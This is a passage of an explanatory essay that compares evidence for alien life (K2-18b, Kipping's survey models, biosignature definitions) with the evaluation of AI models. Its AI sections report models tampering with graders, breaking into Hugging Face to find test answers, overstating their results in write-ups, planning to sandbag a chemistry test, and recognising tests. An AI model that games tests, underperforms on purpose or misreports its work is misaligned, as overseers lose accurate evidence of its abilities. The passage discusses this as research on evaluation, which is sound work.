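The latest analysis is more favourable to the claim, though Madhusudhan co-wrote it. In *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) searched for more than 150 molecules in the atmospheres of K2-18b and nine other planets. For K2-18b, they used five versions of the same observation, each processed with different software. They report their results as Bayes factors. The Bayes factor for a molecule is how many times more probable the evidence is if the atmosphere contains that molecule than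 if it doesn't.

Adding DMS improved the fit in all five versions, with Bayes factors from about 9 to about 270. But adding diethyl sulfide or chloroethane also improved it in all five. In one version, the hydrocarbon 2-butene had a Bayes factor of about 16,000. The data therefore favour some extra molecule without identifying it, and Binet and colleagues say astronomers need more observations to find out which one it is and whether life made it.

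Newspapers often report a claim like this with a single statistical figure, which for K2-18b was "three sigma". That figure measures how unlikely noise alone would be to produce the pattern. It doesn't account for the possibility that a different molecule produced the pattern, or that the DMS is real but came from lifeless chemistry.

### Why most detections could be wrong even with a good test

Suppose astronomers survey 10,000 planets, of which 1% have life, and the signal appears on 90% of the inhabited planets. The 1% is the prior, the probability of life on a planet before anyone looks for the signal. The table gives the results for two confounder rates.

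| | Signal on 5% of lifeless planets | Signal on 0.1% of lifeless planets |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabited planets with the signal | 90 | 90 |
| Lifeless planets with the signal | 495 | About 10 |
| Chance that a planet with the signal has life | 15% | 90% |

The last row is the share of positives that are true. With a confounder rate of 5%, the signal is 18 times as common on inhabited planets as on lifeless ones. Yet about 85% of detections are false, because there are so many more lifeless planets. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2025), in *Life on the Edge*, warn against the base-rate fallacy, which here would be assuming that a 5% false positive rate means only 5% of detections are wrong.

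A more sensitive test would hardly help. If the signal appeared on every inhabited planet instead of 90% of them, the chance of life would rise only from 15% to 17%. Arthur and colleagues therefore advise astronomers to look for signals that lifeless planets rarely produce, even if many inhabited planets don't produce them either. There are plenty of exoplanets to search, and the first aim is to find one inhabited planet rather than count them all. But even with the best choice of signal, a detection is unreliable if the prior is very low. If only one planet in 10,000 had life, a detection would have about an 8% chance of being right even with a confounder rate of 0.1%.

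Looking for two independent signals can help a great deal. Suppose 1% of planets have life, and each signal appears on 90% of inhabited planets and 5% of lifeless ones. If the signals are independent, both appear on 81% of inhabited planets and 0.25% of lifeless ones, so a planet with both has about a 77% chance of having life. But if a single lifeless process always produces both signals, the second adds nothing, and the chance stays at about 15%. This weakens the argument that the features of ALH84001 were convincing together, because one episode of heating or one flow of water could have produced several of them.

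Arthur and colleagues also suggest searching near the edges of the habitable zone, where a lifeless planet would probably freeze or overheat. According to some theories, life helps keep its planet habitable, so a mild climate there would be evidence of life. But life might be rarer near the edges, and the probability that a mild planet there has life depends on both how common life is and how often lifeless planets stay mild.

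### Causes that nobody has thought of

The 5% and 0.1% in these examples are invented. To estimate a real confounder rate, astronomers can model the lifeless processes they know about, but they also have to allow for others that nobody has thought of yet.

Kipping and Wright calculate how small the allowance for an unknown natural process must be. In the best case, astronomers are certain that no known process could produce the signal, which leaves only aliens or an unknown natural process. If the unknown process has a probability of p, the odds in favour of aliens are (1 − p) to p. For these odds to exceed 10 to 1, p has to be below 1/11, or about 9%. For odds of 100 to 1, it has to be below about 1%. Better data on the same signal can't change this, because the calculation already assumes that the signal is beyond doubt.

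In 1967 astronomers picked up radio pulses so regular that they briefly considered an artificial source, but the pulses came from a pulsar, the first anyone had observed. An astronomer who had put the chance of an unknown natural cause below 9% would have been badly wrong. By contrast, it is hard to think of any natural process that could send the digits of pi by laser. Kipping and Wright recommend searching where scientists have reason to think they know nearly all the natural causes.

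### Kipping's model of a survey

Kipping has since asked whether astronomers can avoid guessing the confounder rate by surveying many planets. The model is generous to them. It assumes a perfect telescope that never misses a signal and never registers one that isn't there. Life produces the signal on a share f of the planets, and something else produces it with probability C. A planet shows no signal only if neither does, so:

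probability of a positive = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − C)

This formula gives the same answer if f and C swap values, so positives alone can't show whether life or confounders produced them. Astronomers should expect positives on 30% of planets if life produces the signal on 30% of them and nothing else does, or if there is no life and confounders produce the signal on 30%.

Kipping compares two hypotheses: that life produces the signal on none of the planets, and that it does so on some of them. Since nobody knows f or C, Kipping gives both a diffuse prior, which spreads the probability over the whole range from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, all values are equally likely. Suppose that every one of N planets shows the signal, which is the best possible result for someone hoping to find life. The Bayes factor in favour of life is then:

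1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

Each planet adds less than the one before, so the sum grows slowly. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory might survey about 25 planets, which would give a sum of only 3.9. Kipping counts a Bayes factor of 10 as strong evidence, and the sum first reaches 10 at 12,366 planets, all of them positive. With two other diffuse priors, the survey would need tens of trillions of planets.

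The numbers are so large because the prior allows C to be almost 1. Lifeless planets would then nearly always show the signal, so a long run of positives would be likely even without life. Astronomers would need only 14 positives if they knew that C couldn't exceed 0.9, but 83 if the limit were 0.99 and 461 if it were 0.999. Kipping doubts that anyone could justify choosing one of these limits over another.

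That worry is reasonable for a gas that chemists have barely studied. But the model records only a yes or a no for each planet, and astronomers can learn about C in other ways. For example, if they found oxygen on 25 planets and carbon monoxide on none of them, they could largely exclude one lifeless source of the oxygen, which they couldn't do by counting positives.

### Comparing two groups of planets

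Kipping's solution is to divide the planets into two groups with different amounts of life but the same confounder rate. If all 12 planets in one group show the signal and none of the 12 in the other do, a shared confounder is a very poor explanation. Kipping's formulas then give a Bayes factor of more than 30,000 in favour of life.

With 12 planets in each group, there are 13 × 13 = 169 possible pairs of results. Of these, 40 (24%) are strong evidence for life, 21 are strong evidence against it, and the other 108 are not strong evidence either way. Under the same priors, a single group of 24 could never produce strong evidence for life. With 76 planets or more, at least half of the possible results would be strong evidence for life. Some results are much more likely than others, so these percentages are not chances of success.

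The method still assumes a perfect telescope and uniform priors, but its most demanding assumption is that the confounder rate is the same in both groups. Astronomers would have to divide the planets by a physical feature that affects life, and most such features also affect chemistry. For instance, planets too hot for life have different atmospheres from mild ones. If confounders differed between the groups and life did not, the results could look the same as if only life differed. Dividing the planets would also achieve nothing if life were equally common in both groups.

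Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that have a neighbour there. If life can spread between neighbours, as Smith and Sinapayen also assume, it should be more common in the second group, but there is no obvious reason for the chemistry to differ between the groups. Nobody knows whether enough such planets are close enough to study.

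Binet and colleagues made a less ambitious comparison of ten planets, seven of which are too hot or too large for life. If a fault in the telescope had produced the pattern in K2-18b's spectrum, similar patterns should have appeared in the spectra of those seven. They didn't, but two other mild planets of similar size had spectra resembling K2-18b's. This is good evidence against a fault common to all the observations, but it doesn't help distinguish life from lifeless chemistry that occurs only on mild planets.

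### A classifier that found life where there was none

Some researchers hope that machine learning can recognise life from patterns too complex for people to specify. Such models have distinguished living from non-living samples on Earth with nearly 98% accuracy. In *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) tested how far to trust such results using Avida, a digital world where short computer programs can copy themselves.

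There are about 5.4 trillion possible Avida programs of nine instructions, each chosen from 26. Earlier researchers had tested them all and found that 36,171 can reproduce. Gupta and Adami trained a neural network on most of these replicators and an equal number of random programs that can't reproduce. The network correctly classified 99.97% of programs it had not seen before, half of which could reproduce.

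They then tried to fool it. Starting from a random or uniform sequence, they changed one instruction at a time and kept the change only if the network became more confident that the program was a replicator. In all 1,560 runs, the network's confidence reached 100% within 150 steps, but none of the resulting programs could reproduce. Most were three or four instructions away from a real replicator, so the network had learned roughly what replicators look like but not what makes them work. Most other types of classifier they tried were nearly as easy to fool. The hardest to fool was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

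Samples on Mars wouldn't be selected to fool a classifier. When Gupta and Adami removed that selection by accepting every change instead of only the helpful ones, the highest confidence in each run averaged just 19% to 29%. But false positives would still be a problem because replicators are so rare. In the ordinary test, the network wrongly accepted 2 of 3,618 non-replicators. At that rate, it would accept about three billion of them among all 5.4 trillion programs, and only about one in 80,000 of its detections would be a real replicator. Its near-perfect score came from a test in which half the programs were replicators.

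Gupta and Adami say that their study only suggests a weakness in classifiers that use real chemical data, because they didn't test any such classifiers. In *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?* (Cooper, 2026), Caleb Scharf of NASA, who helps lead a project on AI tools for finding life, says that algorithms could allow for unknown categories instead of choosing only between life and non-life. This would help if the algorithm could detect that a sample was unfamiliar, but the network misclassified the sequences in Avida because they looked familiar.

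### Why an AI model might score too well

A common confounder in AI testing is contamination, where questions or answers from a test were in the model's training data. Evaluators can detect it by reversing Kipping's method. They give one model two sets of questions that require the same ability, but only one set is old enough to have been in the training data. A gap between the scores suggests contamination.

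In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems that models could not have memorized. They matched the problems to a popular arithmetic test and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, but the best models showed little difference. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench, built from more recent software flaws, served a similar purpose. Astronomers can't run an equivalent test, because they can't make a new planet where a known confounder is impossible.

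A model can still cheat on new questions, for example by tampering with the program that marks the answers. Gray Swan, a security company, compared models across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

An evaluator who sees only the final scores has the same problem as Kipping's astronomers. Suppose one model can honestly solve 50% of tasks and can cheat successfully on 30%, while another can solve 30% and cheat on 50%. If a model passes a task whenever it can either solve it or cheat, and its ability to do one is independent of its ability to do the other, both models will pass 65% of the tasks. But evaluators can also read a record of what each model did, remove the opportunity to cheat and run the test again. They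 shouldn't just subtract Gray Swan's percentages from other scores, because a model's tendency to cheat varies from test to test.

Cheating can also be evidence of a dangerous capability. GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's research prototype broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. A score based on any answers they found would not have shown whether they could solve the test, but the break-in was much better evidence of their hacking ability than a high score would have been.

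A model's account of its work can also be misleading. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Anyone who read the write-ups without checking the experiments could have concluded that AI was much closer to automating research than it was.

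Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so the test could no longer show whether a model had invented a method or remembered it. Evaluators can replace the method with a more recent discovery, but they will have to replace it again each time new models learn about the latest one.

### When the test measures something else

A model can pass an honest test on new questions and still lack the ability the test is named after. This is a failure of construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 tests of language models. Many of the tests claimed to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or disputed. Only about 16% of the 445 used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was luck.

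The problem is worse when researchers want to know about a model's motives. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Washoe may have been inventing a name for the swan, or pointing out some water and then a bird. Herbert Terrace, who led a project with a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought Nim was making sentences. After studying video recordings, he found that Nim was often copying signs the teacher had just made.

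Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. Researchers rely too much on anecdotes, attribute human traits to models too readily, and often lack a clear theory or a control condition. For example, they might tell a model to achieve a goal at any cost and then find that it deceives them. The deception could come from a lasting tendency to scheme, or it could come from the instruction, just as Nim's signs came from the teacher. To find out, researchers can run the same scenario without the instruction.

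This criticism applies much less to tests of capability. AISI's finding that both Astra models got through the Zero Energy network doesn't depend on the models' motives. But researchers can't ignore motives altogether, because they need to predict whether a model will do something harmful when nobody has asked it to.

### What a control group removes

A control removes any confounder that affects both sides of a comparison equally, even one nobody has thought of, but not one that affects only one side. Viking's heated soil was a poor control for the oxidant because heat could destroy the oxidant as well as any microbes. The table applies this rule to the cases above.

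| Confounder | Useful comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the telescope | Planets that can't have life, observed with the same instrument | A fault in one observation only |
| A lifeless source of the gas | Planets with less life but the same chemistry | Chemistry that differs between the groups |
| Test answers in the training data | New questions of equal difficulty | Close copies of the new questions in the training data |
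| Cheating | The same task without the opportunity to cheat | Opportunities that nobody has noticed |
| Knowledge of an earlier discovery | A discovery made after the model's training | Hints in older research |
| An instruction that encourages deception | The same scenario without the instruction | Other details that suggest deception |

The table omits poor construct validity because no comparison within a test can fix it. If a biology exam doesn't measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, a second exam with new questions won't either. Evaluators have to compare the exam results with performance on something closer to the feared harm, as researchers did when they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks with or without help from AI.

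## Negative results: what a failure to detect does and does not show

A confounder can lead evaluators to credit a model with an ability it lacks, but when an ability is dangerous, failing to detect it is usually the more harmful mistake. A negative result is reassuring only if the test would probably have detected the ability had it been there.

### Three ways to find nothing

Suppose a biologist drags a net through a lake and catches nothing. The lake may have no animals, or they may be small enough to slip through the mesh. They may also be crabs living on the bottom, where the net never went. A negative result can likewise mean that the target is absent, that it is below the test's detection limit, or that it takes a form the test wasn't designed to detect.

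On Mars, Viking could have missed microbes that were too sparse for its chemical instrument to detect or that did not use the nutrients in the Labeled Release solution. Similarly, a model that breaks into one kind of network once in every 50 attempts will probably fail all ten attempts in a test. Another model might be poor at exploiting software flaws but very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. It could fail a test on a simulated network with no employees, however many attempts it gets.

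Evaluators who suspect that an ability lies below the detection limit can make more attempts, allow more time or add easier tasks. They need a different test if they suspect that they looked for the wrong form of the ability.

Easier tasks can reveal progress that the hardest ones miss. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of the Elite challenges, the hardest in a set that uses real software and hardware. Those results alone would not have shown a difference between the two models, but Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges to Sol's 17%, and 63% of the Easy ones to Sol's 14%.

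The score of zero on Elite challenges doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra had broken into a hardened browser. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, even if it fails at other targets.

### What zero successes rule out

If a model has the same chance of success, r, in every run of a test, and the runs are independent, its chance of failing all n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly treat a success rate as ruled out if it would produce n failures in n runs less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)³⁰ = 0.05 gives a rate of about 9.5%, so after 30 failures in 30 runs, the true success rate could still be anything from zero to about 9.5%.

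| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out (95% limit) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A handy approximation for all but the shortest tests is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

If a model succeeds in 3% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.95. An evaluator who runs the same model 30 times has about a 40% chance of seeing no successes. If each attempt cost $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on the Zero Energy network, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. The danger is greatest when attackers can fail in private, for example by searching their own copy of a program for flaws. On a live network, the first few failures might alert the defenders.

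Running a test more times doesn't help if the same fault spoils every run. For example, if the evaluators gave the model a broken tool, they would learn no more from a thousand failures than from one.

Evaluators can learn more from each failure by recording how far the model got. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts but completed an average of 22 steps. If they count only finished attacks, a model that always stops at step 31 scores zero, the same as one that always stops at step 1.

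### Weak elicitation and faulty answer keys

Evaluators can get a false negative by giving a model too little time, too few tools or poor instructions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with and without web access. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer to one problem with web access because it repeatedly hit its output limit, but it solved the same problem without web access. GPT-6 Astra declared two problems impossible without web access but solved both with it. Each agent had only one run in each condition, so luck may have played a part, but anyone who saw only the failures would have underestimated both models.

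A model's safeguards can also hide its abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, many tests of biological abilities therefore take place after a model's main training but before its developer adds safeguards against misuse.

Sometimes a model's answer is marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several of Astra's correct answers as mistakes. When they consulted the physicists who had written the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Astra's final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

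*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports much worse errors in other tests. Reviewers found errors in 30 of 50 questions on condensed matter, the branch of physics that studies solids and liquids. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87%. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, the reviewers discarded faulty questions instead of repairing them, and the same model's score rose from 47% to 79%. This increase is harder to interpret because the remaining questions may have been easier.

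Faulty answer keys are a particular problem for capability thresholds because they affect the strongest models most. A weak model would have got many of the affected questions wrong anyway. But if 30% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 70%. A company that had promised to add safeguards when a model reached 80% would never have to add them.

### Models that recognise a test

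A model may also do worse in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 92%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before.

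Recognising a test doesn't invalidate the result if the model still tries its best. There is less evidence about deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, than about test recognition. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which OpenAI's o3 read that models with high chemistry scores would not be deployed, then planned to get some of the questions wrong. The researchers had built the scenario to give the model a reason to fail, so it shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

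A low score alone can't show whether a model is weak or holding back. Evaluators can read the model's reasoning, though it might not write down its intentions. They can also train it on a few correct solutions. If its score then rises far more than a few examples could explain, it probably already had the ability. Finally, they can compare its test results with its work for real users, who may have seen it do things it failed to do in the test.

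### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test for uplift in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

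Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the procedures or told them which materials to use. The models' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) did so, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant.

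The models may have been no help, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in either group. They calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7% to 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). If the models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

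Looking for uplift only in completed work may also have been a mistake. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. More of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and they did so about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The models could therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

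Poor elicitation may have reduced the effect. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

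The trial is better evidence about novices than a model's score on a biology exam, but it applies only to the models of mid-2025. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Developers have since released much stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst-case risk. They didn't test trained biologists, who might have spotted the models' mistakes and asked better questions. They also supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial didn't test whether a model would help someone obtain them.

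### The network that only the newer models could break into

GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's Zero Energy network, while both Astra models did so in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and lost a twelfth to an unrelated technical fault. By the same calculation as before, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 78%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its failures are compatible with any rate below about 22%. The Astra models clearly do much better than Sol, but Sol's true success rate could still be above zero.

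AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours for each success and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours. A ten-hour limit would therefore have made even the strongest model look much weaker. Sol had also taken part in the real break-in at Hugging Face, so its failure in the test did not show that it was harmless.

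A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they started as attackers with a foothold in the network. This weakens the evidence that the Astra models could break in from outside, but it makes Sol's failure more informative, because Sol failed even with the extra access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

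The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have escaped notice. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do things that Zero Energy didn't require.

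A negative result can also go out of date quickly. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. On a separate set of expert-level hacking tasks, no model had succeeded before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

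Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. If the best model today fails at a task four times as long as those it can do reliably, a model that can do it would be 16 months away at the earlier rate and a little over nine months away at the later one. Newer models have since beaten those projections too, so a model could gain the ability months before a yearly test detected it.

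### Acting without a detection

When a test fails to detect a dangerous ability but doesn't rule it out, a company has to decide what to do. Anthropic faced this decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Under the second condition, an inconclusive test doesn't excuse developers from adding protections, because they have to show that the model lacks the ability.

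Anthropic applied its stronger AI Safety Level 3 protections to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed them. The protections included programs called classifiers that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold for requiring them.

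Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required the protections, but that the company had started work on them because it expected later models might require them. Much of that work was already done by the time of the decision.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

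The monitoring system applied the same principle to single events. According to OpenAI, by 18 August staff who received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting for secure environments then.

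If OpenAI had waited to act until 1 September, when it concluded that Astra was indeed Critical, people would have worked with the model for another 25 days under weaker controls. The precautions were expensive, but it is hard to say how much of the expense came from the decision to act early, because some were a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

A simple calculation shows why it can make sense to act on a possibility. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, L the loss if the harm occurs, and p the probability that it occurs without them. If the company does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it adds safeguards that prevent the harm completely, it loses C for certain. The safeguards are therefore worth their cost when

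C < p × L, or p > C ÷ L

If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, a probability above 2% is enough to justify them. For example, it would be worth spending $20 million to avoid a 3% chance of losing $1 billion, because the expected loss is $30 million. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the probability would have to be above 4%.

In this formula, p is the chance of harm, which is lower than the chance that the model has the dangerous ability. If there is a 40% chance that a model has the ability, and a 10% chance that a model with the ability would cause the harm, p is 4%.

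An astronomer deciding whether to announce alien life has the opposite problem. Suppose a false announcement would do harm F, and delaying a true one until better data arrive would do harm D. If p is the probability that the life is real, announcing now does less expected harm when (1 − p) × F < p × D, or equivalently when p > F ÷ (F + D). If a false alarm does 49 times as much harm as a delay, the astronomer should wait until p exceeds 98%.

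These numbers are invented, but false alarms really are the error astronomers fear most. After a mistaken announcement, the public may distrust the next one, and other researchers may spend years on a false signal. Waiting usually does little harm, because microbes on another planet will still be there when a better telescope is ready. But criminals could exploit a dangerous AI model while its developer waited for better evidence.

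The difference comes from the decision, not the field. When the Apollo 11 crew returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them for about three weeks in case they had brought back microbes, although few scientists expected the Moon to have any. Nobody would have announced life on the Moon on such evidence, but three weeks of isolation was worth it to avoid even a slight chance of an epidemic.

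### The objection that nothing can be ruled out

Critics can object that testers can almost never rule out an ability in a model, because a cleverer prompt might always reveal it. If safeguards are required whenever an ability can't be ruled out, every model will need them regardless of its test results.

The safeguards can also cause harm. OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. If the checks delay the repair of a hospital's software, they add to the risk they are meant to reduce. C should include that harm as well as the financial cost.

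The calculation answers part of this objection because it justifies safeguards only when the probability of harm exceeds C ÷ L, not whenever harm is possible. A good negative result can bring the probability below that level. Take the model with a 40% chance of having the ability, and suppose again that the safeguards are worth their cost when the chance of harm is above 2%. The model then fails a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, and that no model without it would pass. The chance that it has the ability falls to about 6%, and the chance of harm to 0.6%, so the company can do without the safeguards. If only 30% of capable models would have passed the test, the chance of harm falls only to about 3.2%, and the company should add the safeguards. Companies therefore have a reason to pay for better tests, which can spare them needless safeguards.

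Anthropic and OpenAI also do not apply the rule in every case. Anthropic had concluded that Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger protections. For Opus 4, it ruled out the need for protections one level above those it applied. OpenAI had rated Sol below Critical.

But a company can also rule out a dangerous capability too easily. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes Anthropic for ruling out the need for AI Safety Level 4 without publicly defining that level, even though it had promised in 2023 to have done so by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed what the levels meant. Even so, outsiders can't check a claim that a model falls short of an unpublished standard.

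The objection is harder to answer when the possible harm is enormous. If L is 10,000 times C, the safeguards are worth their cost at any probability above 0.01%, and nobody can estimate the risk from a new model that precisely. The rule then does apply to almost every capable model. Developers can match the safeguards to the evidence, starting with cheap measures such as monitoring and reserving long delays for models that come close to passing the tests.

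When Anthropic judged in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, it admitted that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had already committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

A company could make its judgments easier to check by stating before a test what result would rule out an ability. For instance, it might require that a team with full access to the model get no successes in 300 runs, and that the same team show it can bring out the ability in a model known to have it. Zero successes in 300 runs would put an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, and the second requirement would show that the team could recognise the ability when it was there.

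## How strong the evidence must be before a detection is declared

Astrobiologists and AI developers both have to decide how much evidence justifies announcing a detection, and how to describe evidence that falls short. Astrobiologists have made this harder by using the word "biosignature" for weak, strong and conclusive evidence.

### What people mean by "biosignature"

Gillen, Jeancolas and colleagues compare the definitions in use in *The Call for a New Definition of Biosignature*. NASA's 2003 astrobiology roadmap gave a strict definition, under which finding a biosignature means finding life. In 2018 David Catling and colleagues deliberately loosened it to anything that provides evidence of life. An astronomer who announces a biosignature might therefore mean that life has been found, or only that there is some evidence of it.

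Gillen and colleagues think the looser definition is too broad. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell saw lines on Mars and thought they were canals Martians had dug to carry water from the poles. Under that definition, Lowell could have called the lines biosignatures because they were some evidence of life, even though most scientists at the time thought geology or an optical illusion might explain them. Gillen and colleagues would use the word only if life could have produced the feature in that environment and researchers have "reasonably explored and ruled out" the potential non-living causes.

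Scientists can meet this standard without excluding causes that nobody has thought of. But they may disagree about what is reasonable. Few people had looked for lifeless sources of phosphine, for example, when researchers proposed it as a biosignature. A feature could also stop being a biosignature as soon as a chemist discovered a new reaction that produces it without life.

In *Is There Such a Thing as a Biosignature?*, Malaterre, ten Kate and colleagues consider whether scientists should stop using the word "biosignature" because it confuses the public and causes pointless disputes between disciplines. Scientists once managed without it. The Viking team wrote of "evidence", and the 1996 paper on the meteorite ALH84001 used "biomarker". "Biosignature" spread during the controversy over that meteorite and now appears in the plans of the American and European space agencies. Malaterre and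 colleagues conclude that banning it would be impractical, and they offer a checklist of questions for finding out exactly what a reported biosignature is supposed to show. This seems more likely to work than a new definition, because readers can use the checklist even if the scientists who made the claim have never heard of it.

### Seven levels, and a spotted rock on Mars

Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021), in *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, proposed grading each claim of detecting life on a seven-level Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale. NASA compares it with the scale its engineers use to rate how ready equipment is for flight. Green and colleagues hoped scientists would state the level in their papers and journalists would use it to set the public's expectations.

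Cheyava Falls is a good test case. NASA's Perseverance rover drilled this rock in July 2024 in an ancient river valley on Mars. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the rock, a mudstone, contains organic carbon and small spots that appear to be rich in two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite. On Earth, microbes in mud can produce both minerals as they get energy from organic matter. NASA called the find a "potential biosignature". Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, called it the closest anyone had come to discovering life on Mars.

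The last column of the table is a judgment based on the published findings, not an official grade.

| Level | What researchers must show | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have detected a signal that life is known to produce | Yes |
| 2 | The signal isn't contamination | Yes for the minerals, which are part of the rock |
| 3 | Life could produce the signal in that environment | Probably, since the rock was once wet mud |
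| 4 | Every known non-living source is implausible there | Not yet |
| 5 | A second, independent signal also points to life | No |
| 6 | Later observations exclude explanations that others proposed after the announcement | No |
| 7 | Independent observations find further biological behaviour that researchers had predicted | No |

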